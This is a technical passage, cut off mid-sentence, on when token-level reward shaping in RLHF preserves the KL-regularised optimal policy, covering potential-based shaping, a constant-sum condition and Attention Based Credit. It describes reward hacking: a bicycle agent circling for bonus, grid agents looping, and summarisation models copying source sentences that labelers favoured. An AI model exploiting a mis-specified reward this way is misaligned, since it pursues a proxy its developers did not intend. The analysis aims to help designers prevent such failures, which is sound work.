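# When token-level reward shaping preserves or distorts what preference training optimizes

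## What does preference training optimize, and where do token-level rewards enter?

After a language model has learned to predict text, preference training uses people's judgments of which responses are better to change how the model answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Researchers in this setting call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions.

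The score covers a whole response, but the model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A single score after several hundred tokens gives little indication of which ones contributed to it. Many methods therefore add rewards for single tokens or intermediate steps. Some of these rewards make learning easier without changing the best policy, while others change it, so that training optimizes for a goal nobody chose. Distinguishing between them requires an exact statement of what preference training optimizes without these rewards.

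### From pairwise choices to a score

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set out the pipeline that later work built on. They asked people to choose among responses because people in early trials struggled to give consistent numerical grades.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x,y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

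P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))].

This equals σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores are each chosen half the time, and a response that scores 1 higher than the other is chosen about 73% of the time. Fitting a reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over pairs in which a person chose y_w and rejected y_l. The fitted r(x,y) is the sequence-level reward, a single score for a complete response.

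Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this ambiguity is harmless, because a shift that depends only on the prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

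Bradley–Terry makes the strong assumption that labelers share one hidden score, and it treats all disagreement between them as noise. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and of summaries, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

### The KL-regularised objective

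Simply maximising the score would be a bad idea. When Ziegler's group discuss a sentiment task with a known reward, they expect unconstrained optimization to produce incoherent text. The standard remedy is a penalty for departing from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model from which preference training starts. The KL-regularised objective is

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy π produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and the positive number β sets the price of separation. Ziegler and colleagues give the penalty several jobs: it keeps some variety in the output, it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it supplies the pressure towards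 coherence that the labelers' instructions left out. The same objective applies when the score comes from an automatic check of correctness instead of human preferences, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

The objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r in the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore unique, which *EXACT* (2026) derives instead from the strict concavity of the objective.

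To illustrate the formula, we can use one prompt with three possible responses, each with reference probability 1/3, and set β to 0.5. This example is simple enough to reuse for every kind of token-level reward.

| Response | Tokens | Reward r | r/β | exp(r/β) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.389 | 7.389 / 13.342 = 0.554 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.953 | 4.953 / 13.342 = 0.371 |
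| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 / 13.342 = 0.075 |

The divisor 13.342 is the sum of the exponentials, since the equal reference probabilities cancel. The optimal policy still produces B more than a third of the time, although A scores higher, because always producing A would incur a larger penalty. A policy that always produces A gets a reward of 1.0 but a penalty of 0.5 × log 3 = 0.549, for a total of 0.451. The unchanged reference policy gets 0.6 with no penalty. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.851 and a penalty of 0.105, for a total of 0.746.

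*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a very large penalty coefficient β keeps the solution close to the reference policy, while a β near zero concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce. In the example, setting β = 0.1 gives A a probability of 0.881, B 0.119 and C almost zero.

Actual training may stop short of π\*. In the sentiment task, where the reward was known, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal reward. After two million sampled continuations, their policies still earned much less than this optimum, though further training closed most of the gap.

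### The same problem, token by token

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually work on a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task in terms of states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the version for text, the token MDP. A state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and an action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice. An end-of-sequence token ends the episode. Since each state contains its full history, only one sequence of tokens can lead to it, so the possible responses form a tree.

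Common practice is to give the final token the full score r(x,y) and every earlier token 0. In this tree, response A receives 0 and then 1.0, response B receives 0, 0, 0 and then 0.8, and response C receives 0 twice. The KL penalty is easier to divide among tokens, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each token's share can be −β log(π/π_ref) evaluated at that token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes this arrangement, with the score on the last token and a penalty on every token, for PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that much RLHF work uses.

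Splitting the penalty this way does not change the problem. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that treating the whole response as one action is equivalent to treating each token as an action, as long as rewards are not discounted for arriving later. With a discount of 0.9 per token, A's reward would be worth 0.900 when the first token is chosen and B's only 0.583, so the discount alone would bias training toward short answers.

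Suppose that A, B and C start with different tokens, and that the first token determines the rest of the response. Under the optimal policy, A's first token carries a penalty of 0.5 × log(0.554/0.333) = 0.254, so A nets 1.0 − 0.254 = 0.746. B nets 0.8 − 0.054 = 0.746. C is less likely than under the reference policy, so the penalty term adds to its reward, bringing it to 0.746 as well. All three responses therefore have the same net reward at the optimum, and shifting probability between them would gain nothing.

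The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards from that state onward when a given policy writes the rest. The advantage of an action is the expected sum after taking that action, minus the value of the state. Ignoring the KL penalty, the value at the prompt under the reference policy is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6, so the first tokens of A, B and C have advantages of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. All later tokens have an advantage of zero because no choices remain after the first token. Advantages depend on the policy as well as the token. Under the optimal policy, for example, the value at the prompt rises to 0.851, and the advantage of B's first token falls to −0.051.

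### Why people add token-level rewards

Extra rewards would be unnecessary if the advantages were exact, because exact advantages already assign credit to each token. In practice, a separate network has to estimate them by predicting a response's final score from only part of it. Han and Hu note that this is often hard, and that many methods avoid it by using the score of the whole response at every token. GRPO, for example, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt and applies the result to all of its tokens, whether they are good or bad.

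Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* that intermediate tokens get no relevant feedback apart from the KL term. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a side effect that occurs when the algorithm discounts later rewards. The final score shrinks to very little by the time it reaches the early tokens, while the KL terms arrive at every step. The estimated value of an early token then mostly reflects future KL penalties and hardly reflects the reward that training is meant to increase. Weakening the discount helps, but it makes the estimate more sensitive to whatever might happen in the rest of the response.

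Recent evidence suggests that assigning credit more finely improves results. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares two algorithms that compute identical advantages for each of several rewards and differ only in how they assign those advantages to tokens. The one that assigns credit to the relevant tokens had the best average results on all three tasks and with all six models. This supports the case for token-level credit, but it does not show that any particular added reward is safe, since both algorithms start from the same rewards.

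Asking people to label tokens is expensive, and Koo reports that the labelers disagree considerably. Developers instead get token-level rewards by dividing the reward model's score among tokens, adding fixed bonuses or penalties, computing rewards from a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, which skips the separate reward model), or grading intermediate reasoning steps (process supervision).

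### Three meanings of "preserved"

Papers that propose such additions often claim that they preserve the optimal policy. This can mean at least three things, some stronger than others.

Exact invariance is the most demanding standard. It requires the KL-regularised objective to have the same optimal distribution before and after the token-level reward is added. In the example, the probabilities at the new optimum must still be 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075, so it is not enough for the policy to still favour A.

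A weaker guarantee is that shaping preserves the set of reward-maximising policies, those that earn the highest expected reward when the KL penalty is dropped. In the example, the only such policy always writes A. Suppose each response receives its score a second time at the last token, so that the rewards become 2.0, 1.6 and 0. Always writing A is still the only reward-maximising policy. But the KL-regularised optimum, which is the distribution preference training aims at, moves to A 0.681, B 0.306 and C 0.012, exactly as if β had been halved.

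The distinction is easy to miss because the classic theorem on potential-based shaping, from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), concerns the set of optimal policies in ordinary reinforcement learning. Potential-based shaping builds token rewards from differences between numbers assigned to states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses separately which reward changes preserve the set of optimal policies and which preserve the policy that comes from an entropy-regularised objective, a close relative of the KL-regularised one.

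One-way preservation is weaker still. Every policy that is optimal after the addition was optimal before it, but some previously optimal policies may no longer be. If B's reward is raised to 1.0, it ties with A, and any mixture of the two maximises reward. Adding 0.1 to A's reward then makes always writing A the only optimal policy. Training on the new reward still ends in a policy that was optimal under the old one, which may be enough for a robot that must reach a goal by any of several equally good routes. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) sets a similar requirement that the altered task must lead the system to end up somewhere that optimal behaviour in the original task would also have led, though the policies themselves may differ. Losing ties can matter more for a language model, because it may then give one stock answer instead of varied ones.

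Under the KL-regularised objective, one-way preservation is equivalent to exact invariance. The optimum is unique, so if the policy that is optimal after shaping was also optimal before, the optimum has not changed. A one-way guarantee for a KL-regularised method is therefore either stronger than it looks or, more likely, a guarantee about reward maximisation without the KL penalty.

An added reward can preserve the optimal policies for one original reward but not for others. Adding the score a second time kept the reward-maximising set only because the addition was a copy of the score. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an addition preserves the optimal set for every possible original reward only if all policies would tie under the addition alone. Such an addition also preserves the full ranking of policies. Someone who designs a token-level bonus before knowing what the reward model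 will favour needs a guarantee that holds for every original reward.

### What preservation cannot fix

All three meanings take the sequence-level reward as given. If the reward model is wrong, an added token-level reward that preserves the objective also preserves the error.

The summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues are an example of such a mistake. Their models trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases respectively. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the labelers were measuring something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. With these preferences as the training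 signal, better credit assignment would presumably have taught the models to copy sooner.

Policies with matching reward-model scores can also differ in true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, in which training pauses, the current policy becomes the new reference, and training resumes. In theory, k rounds at strength β have the same optimum as one run at β/k. In the experiments, the reward-model scores were consistent with this, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β.

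In the three-response example, suppose people would on reflection rate B above A, but the reward model has the order wrong. Every exactly invariant addition still leads to a probability of 0.554 for A and 0.371 for B. A cruder bonus that happened to favour longer responses might match their preferences better, but only by introducing a second error that offsets the first.

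## Which token-level rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged?

An added token-level reward leaves the KL-regularised optimal policy unchanged if and only if the added rewards sum to the same total for every complete response to a given prompt. The individual rewards can be arbitrarily large or uneven. This constant-sum condition takes a few lines to prove for text. It sharpens a theorem that reinforcement learning researchers proved in 1999, after a learning program had started riding a bicycle in circles.

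### A bicycle that circled for reward

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent (the program that chooses the actions) to balance on a bicycle and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward while heading toward the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

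Toryn Klassen's 2016 class presentation on Ng and colleagues gives a simple example in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going back and forth gains 1 per round trip. With no time limit or discounting, repeating this eventually yields more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

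Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the failure on a 20 × 20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned a bonus of 1. Over 100 episodes, averaged across 50 runs, the agent with the bonus got worse at reaching the goal as it learned, because it had found a loop that kept earning the bonus. Moving right and down does lead to the goal, and when the researchers converted the bonus into differences of potentials, the agent learned much faster than with no bonus.

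### Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem

A potential is a number Φ(s) assigned to each state s. In potential-based shaping, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition preserves the set of optimal policies for any choice of Φ. A designer can pick a poor potential and slow learning down, but the best policies stay the best.

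The proof adds up F along a path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Without discounting, the sum is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. With discounting, the shaping rewards sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so Φ(s₀) shifts the return of every policy equally. In a discounted task that never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, such as text generation, it is zero only if the designer sets the final potential to zero.

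The argument also works one state at a time. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of those actions does not change. The values shift by this amount under any policy, so a policy that falls 0.01 short of the best return in the original task also falls 0.01 short in the shaped task.

In Klassen's example, suitable potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive positions on the way to the goal. A step forward still earns 3 extra, but a step back now loses 3 extra, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus was added. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this result is often overstated. Single steps around a loop can still carry positive shaping rewards, but potentials prevent a loop from raising the total return.

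A good choice for the potential Φ(s) is the value of s under the current policy, which makes each shaped reward equal, on average, to the advantage of the action taken. In the three-response example, suppose the potentials are the values under the reference policy, with 0 for a finished response. The rewards of the first tokens then become 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, the advantages from the previous section. Every later token gets 0, because subtracting the potential before the last token cancels the score received there. Every response's total falls by 0.6, the value at the prompt, so the optimal policy doesn't change. In practice the designer has to approximate the values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that for some algorithms a fixed potential has the same effect as a better initial guess at those values.

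### What the necessity claim covers

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that for any bonus without the potential-based form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot rule that out. People often overstate this result, but such a bonus is not guaranteed to do harm. Ng and colleagues themselves claim only that other changes to the reward can lead to worse policies when the designer assumes nothing more about the decision process. (They set aside multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which also preserves the optimal policies when there is no KL penalty.) Harutyunyan and colleagues note in a footnote that the form is necessary given no knowledge of the dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to new states.

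*Calculus on MDPs* extends the claim to designers who know something about which transitions are possible. The original proof assumes that, for all the designer knows, any action in any state might lead to any other state. But someone designing a bonus for a grid knows that an agent cannot jump across it, even if the positions of the walls are uncertain. Under the extended theorem, the potential-based form is still necessary if different actions could lead to the different possible next states, and if the bonus must leave the optimal policy unchanged for every possible original reward.

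The designer of a text reward knows the dynamics completely, since choosing a token just appends it. Ng and colleagues' necessity claim therefore does not cover the token MDP, and it cannot be used to show that a token-level bonus must be potential-based. The extended theorem does cover the token MDP, because different tokens always lead to different states, but it requires a discount factor below 1 and no KL penalty. Preference training usually has no discount and always has the penalty. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective allows a direct argument with a stronger conclusion.

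### The constant-sum condition

Suppose a designer adds a reward f_t at each token t of a response, and let S(x,y) = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T be the total for the complete response y to the prompt x. The f_t can depend on anything in the prompt and the response so far, but not on the policy in training. Since the objective counts only totals, adding the token rewards has the same effect as replacing r(x,y) with r(x,y) + S(x,y). The formula for the optimum then becomes

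π′(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp([r(x,y) + S(x,y)]/β) / Z′(x) = π\*(y|x) exp(S(x,y)/β) / M(x).

Here π\* is the original optimal policy. Adding S(x,y) to the reward multiplies each response's probability under π\* by exp(S(x,y)/β) and divides it by M(x), the average of exp(S(x,y)/β) over responses from π\*, so that the new probabilities add to one.

If S is the same for every response to x, the multiplier exp(S(x,y)/β) equals M(x), so the two cancel and π′ = π\*. Conversely, if π′ = π\*, the multiplier must equal M(x) for every response the policy can produce, so S(x,y) = β log M(x), which depends only on the prompt. The optimal policy is therefore unchanged if and only if the total S is constant across responses to the same prompt.

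The constant can differ between prompts, just as the overall level of the reward model's scores can. Random noise in the added rewards also leaves the optimum unchanged if each response's average total meets the condition. The total can also vary among responses that have zero probability under the reference policy, but this exception rarely helps because language models ordinarily give every token some probability.

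A developer can check the condition without β or the reward model by summing the proposed token rewards over each of several complete responses to one prompt and comparing the totals. Any mismatch proves that the added rewards change the optimal policy. Matching totals in a sample don't prove that the policy is unchanged, because other responses might have different totals, so a guarantee has to come from how the rewards are constructed.

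When the condition fails, the same formula gives the change in the optimal policy. The added token rewards multiply the odds of response y₁ over y₂ by exp([S(x,y₁) − S(x,y₂)]/β). If the two totals differ by 0.1, the odds change by a factor of 1.22 when β is 0.5, by 2.72 when β is 0.1, and by 7.39 when β is 0.05, so a weaker KL penalty makes the optimum more sensitive to stray token rewards. Small errors can also add up over long responses. An error of 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, totals 0.5 over 500 tokens. At β = 0.1, this changes the odds relative to a response without the error by a factor of 148.

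### Every token reward is a difference of potentials

The constant-sum condition seems to have little to do with potentials, but in text any addition that meets it is potential-based. The potential to use is the running sum. After t tokens, set

Φ(s_t) = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_t − S(x),

where S(x) is the common total. Moving from one state to the next changes this number by exactly f_{t+1}, so without discounting the added reward is the potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. At the prompt the potential is −S(x), and at the end of every response it is 0.

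The construction works because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given state in the token MDP, so the running sum at that state has only one possible value. The bicycle, by contrast, can return to the same spot after one lap or ten with different amounts of bonus, so its position doesn't determine the running sum.

Because text generation has a tree structure, the running sum without the constant S(x) exists for any token-level reward, even one that badly distorts the optimum. Every added reward is therefore a difference of potentials, so the label "potential-based" guarantees nothing unless the potentials at the ends of the responses also agree. In a problem with loops, the difference form stops an agent from gaining reward by circling, as the bicycle did, but text generation has no loops, so all of the protection comes from the condition on the last potential.

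*Calculus on MDPs* contains a test that fails for the same reason. It defines the curl of a reward by comparing two-step paths that share a start state and an end state. If two such paths earn different totals, the reward cannot be potential-based. Under an extra assumption about how the paths rejoin, zero curl also proves that adding the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But two different token sequences never lead to the same state, so there are no paths to compare, and every token-level reward has zero curl whether or not it changes the optimal policy. Only reward totals over complete responses can distinguish the two cases.

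### Resetting the last potential

The same three responses illustrate the arithmetic, with β = 0.5 and scores of 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. The potential is 0 at the prompt and 0.4 after A's first token. Along B, it rises to 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.7. It stays at 0 along C, and it returns to 0 when any response ends.

| Response | Potential after each token | Added token rewards | Added total | Total with score |
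|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0 | +0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0 | +0.3, +0.2, +0.2, −0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Early tokens now get immediate feedback, and B's last token receives 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 instead of 0.8. The total rewards are unchanged, so the optimal probabilities are still 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075.

If the developer skips the reset, each finished response keeps the potential it had just before its last token. The last token then adds no bonus, and the bonuses from earlier tokens stay in the total.

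| Response | Added token rewards | Total with score | exp(total/β) | New optimum | Original optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4, 0 | 1.4 | 16.445 | 0.438 | 0.554 |
| B | +0.3, +0.2, +0.2, 0 | 1.5 | 20.086 | 0.535 | 0.371 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.027 | 0.075 |

Under the new optimum, the policy produces B more often than A, although the reward model still scores A higher. A developer who watched only the average reward model score would conclude that shaping had helped, because the score rises from 0.851 to 0.866 as the policy produces C less often. But the KL penalty also rises, from 0.105 to 0.153, so the full objective, which is the score minus the penalty, falls from 0.746 to 0.713.

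Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem in tasks that end. In his counterexample, an agent chooses between two final states with rewards of 0 and 100. The zero-reward state has a potential of 1,000, and the other has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, shaping makes the two moves worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent does better by choosing the zero-reward state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Shaping then changes the optimal policy, even though the added reward has exactly the form in Ng and colleagues' theorem.

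After the shaping terms telescope, the return still contains γ^T Φ(s_T), the discounted potential of the state where the episode stops. The agent's actions determine that state, so this term rewards particular endings. Grześ fixes this by setting Φ(s_T) to zero wherever an episode stops. The final shaping term then offsets whatever the agent gained or lost from earlier changes in potential.

The last potential has to be zero. Setting the last shaping reward to zero is not enough, because the states just before the end can have unequal potentials. Grześ recommended zeroing the last reward in earlier work but withdrew that advice in the 2017 paper. The second table has this error, since the last token of each response adds nothing and A and B keep 0.4 and 0.7. The requirement is easy to miss in the original theorem. Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined in goal states, where no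 actions remain, but the potential of a goal state still enters the reward for the step that leads into it.

A nonzero final potential can be harmless when a problem has only one final state. In Klassen's example, the goal keeps a potential of 9, but the optimal policy doesn't change because every route to the goal ends with the same 9. In text generation, every complete response is a separate final state, and the purpose of preference training is to choose among them. Zero is a convenient final potential, but any other number would work if it were the same for every response to the prompt.

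Length limits can also cause errors. Grześ points out that when a procedure stops episodes after a fixed number of steps, the state where it stops counts as final, whatever that state is. For a language model, this means the potential needs to be reset to zero when a response is cut off at the token limit, just as when it ends with an end-of-sequence token. Code that resets the potential only at an end-of-sequence token would leave bonuses or penalties on cut-off responses, giving the policy a reason to reach the limit or avoid it.

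### Without the KL penalty, more gets through

The constant-sum condition is strict because each response's probability under the KL-regularised optimum depends on its total reward, so adding more to one response's total than to another's changes the optimal policy. Without the KL penalty, an addition can change every total and still leave the optimal policy unchanged, as long as the same responses have the highest total.

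Suppose the added totals are 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for C, making the new totals 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. A still has the highest total, so the reward-maximising policy is unchanged and an ordinary guarantee of policy invariance would hold. But with β = 0.5, the KL-regularised optimum moves from 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075 to 0.457, 0.374 and 0.168, making C, the lowest-scoring response, more than twice as likely. Lowering β moves both the original and altered optima closer to the reward-maximising policy, but they still differ. At β = 0.05, the original optimum gives A a probability of 0.982, and the altered one gives it 0.881.

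The extra freedom depends on knowing the original reward. If an addition must leave the optimal policy unchanged for every original reward, all policies must score equally under the addition alone, as the previous section noted. For text, this is the constant-sum condition. With the KL penalty, an addition must meet that condition even if it only has to work for one known reward model.

Skalse and colleagues describe both cases in general decision processes. For ordinary optimal policies, they characterise the permitted changes with a function Ψ that acts as a new set of state values. If an action was optimal before the change, its altered reward plus the discounted Ψ of the state it leads to must equal Ψ of the current state. Otherwise, that sum must be less than Ψ of the current state, by any amount. In the three-response example, replacing the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0 with 1, 0 and −50 would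 leave A as the only best response.

For policies that maximise reward plus entropy (a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are), the permitted changes narrow to two kinds. The first is potential-based shaping, with potentials of zero in final states. The second, which applies when the environment responds at random, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Appending a token has only one outcome, so only potential-based shaping can change the rewards for text.

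This theorem carries over to preference training because the KL penalty is an entropy bonus in disguise. Writing H(π) for the entropy of the policy,

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[r + β log π_ref] + βH(π).

The KL-regularised problem with reward r is thus the entropy-regularised problem with reward r + β log π_ref, and a token-level term added to r is simply added to the reward in both. Skalse and colleagues assume a discount factor strictly below 1, so their theorem does not cover the usual undiscounted case. It still agrees with the direct proof, and it confirms that the strictness comes from the penalty rather than from anything specific to text.

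### What preference data cannot determine

Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons between complete trajectories, with choices following the Bradley–Terry formula, cannot distinguish two rewards that differ by potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state. (Rewards on steps that the agent can never reach are also undetermined.) The starting potentials must be equal because the two trajectories in a comparison can begin in different states. Preference data for language models normally compares two responses to the same prompt, so the starting potential can also vary between prompts without affecting the comparisons.

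For text, then, the token-level differences that the comparisons leave undetermined are exactly those that don't affect the KL-regularised optimum. Two reward models might assign very different rewards to individual tokens, yet predict identical choices between complete responses and lead to the same optimal policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the reverse problem of inferring a reward from a policy, where the same ambiguity arises. Even someone who could observe an optimal policy perfectly could not tell whether its developers had used shaping that met the constant-sum condition.

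Potentials that don't affect judgments of whole responses would affect judgments of unfinished ones if people chose between fragments according to the reward collected so far. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that such choices would determine the reward of every possible step. In the first table, A's first token earns 0.4 and B's earns 0.3, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose A's opening 52.5% of the time. Without shaping, both first tokens earn 0, and the prediction is 50%. However, reward models for preference training mostly learn from whole responses, and that data is consistent with any division of a score among the tokens that keeps the total the same.

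## Does spreading a reward model's score over the tokens keep the objective?

Spreading the score over the tokens keeps the objective if the token rewards replace the score and add up to it. Researchers call this reward redistribution. Each response keeps the same total, so the KL-regularised optimum stays the same however unevenly a method divides the score. But PPO and similar algorithms credit a token only with rewards from that token onward, so training can still move away from the optimum if a token's share of the score depends on words the model writes later.

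### Attention Based Credit

Most reward models are transformers, networks in which each token's internal representation draws on those of other tokens. Attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one, set how much it draws from each. The reward model computes its score from the representation of the last token, so that token's attention weights give some indication of which words mattered. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to divide the score. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), has four steps:

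1. The policy writes a complete response, and the reward model scores it.
2. ABC reads the last token's attention weights in the reward model's last layer and averages them over the layer's attention heads, which compute attention in parallel.
3. It discards the weights on the prompt and rescales the others to sum to one over the response.
4. It multiplies each token's weight by the score.

If a four-token response scores 0.8 and the weights are 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the tokens receive 0.08, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.24. The reward model already computes the weights when it scores the response, so using them adds almost no computation. One drawback is that every token reward has the same sign as the score, so a bad phrase in a good response still gets a positive reward.

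The 2024 experiments used PPO on a single GPU. GPT-2 wrote film reviews, which a classifier scored for positive sentiment. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered requests. Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary training, which puts the whole score on the last token, and with training that splits the score evenly across all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

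| Task | Score on last token | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Averages over training reflect speed as well as final quality. On film reviews, ABC needed fewer than half the steps to match ordinary training's best reward. On summaries, the intervals overlap. In dialogue, splitting the score evenly accounted for 0.66 of the 0.77 improvement, so the attention weights added little. AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic judge, still rated the ABC model's answers better than the ordinary model's 69% of the time.

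Training with ABC or the even split also stayed stable when Chan and colleagues required longer film reviews, up to 140–160 tokens, whereas ordinary training often found a good policy and then lost it. The researchers did not tune the settings extensively, so ordinary training might have done better with other settings.

### When the total doubles

Chan and colleagues give two formulas for using the token rewards. The first adds them to the original score, which the last token still receives. The token rewards sum to that score, so every response's total doubles. As in the earlier example that counted each score twice, the reward-maximising policies stay the same, but the KL-regularised optimum moves as if β had been halved.

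The second formula is a mixture in which each token receives w times its share of the score r, and the last token also receives (1 − w)r, where w is between 0 and 1. The total is wr + (1 − w)r = r, so the mixture has exact invariance for every w, including w = 1. Chan and colleagues warn that their guarantee would fail at w = 1, where the original reward drops out of the formula, but the risk is in the additive formula, which their guarantee covers and which changes the KL-regularised optimum.

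The experiments kept totals constant, so the doubling didn't affect them. Their settings also included an adaptive KL controller, which adjusts β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The optimum depends only on r/β, so if the rewards doubled, a controller that held the same divergence at the optimum would have to double β, which would leave the policy unchanged. A fixed β would not offset the doubling.

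Chan and colleagues' proof uses potential-based shaping. They define the potential of an unfinished response as the final score times the sum of the attention weights so far. The doubling occurs because this potential equals the score, rather than zero, at the end of the response.

The proof has another problem, which resetting the last potential would not fix. A potential must assign one number to each state, but the score and attention weights come from the finished response. When the policy samples its tokens, the same opening can lead to many responses with different scores and weights. Chan and colleagues define their notation for a model that always picks its most likely next token, so each opening has only one continuation. They suggest taking expectations to cover sampling, but ABC uses the score and weights of the single response the policy sampled. Their conclusion about reward-maximising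 policies is still correct, because doubling every total does not change which one is highest.

### When a share depends on later tokens

ABC computes its shares afterwards, which affects the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the policy's parameters) but not the KL-regularised optimum, because the optimum depends only on totals.

Policy-gradient algorithms estimate this direction from sampled responses. One correct estimate multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the response's total reward. To reduce noise, most implementations replace the total with the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current token to the end. This is normally safe because a token cannot change a reward that came before it. If the opening of the response fixes an earlier reward f_k, then

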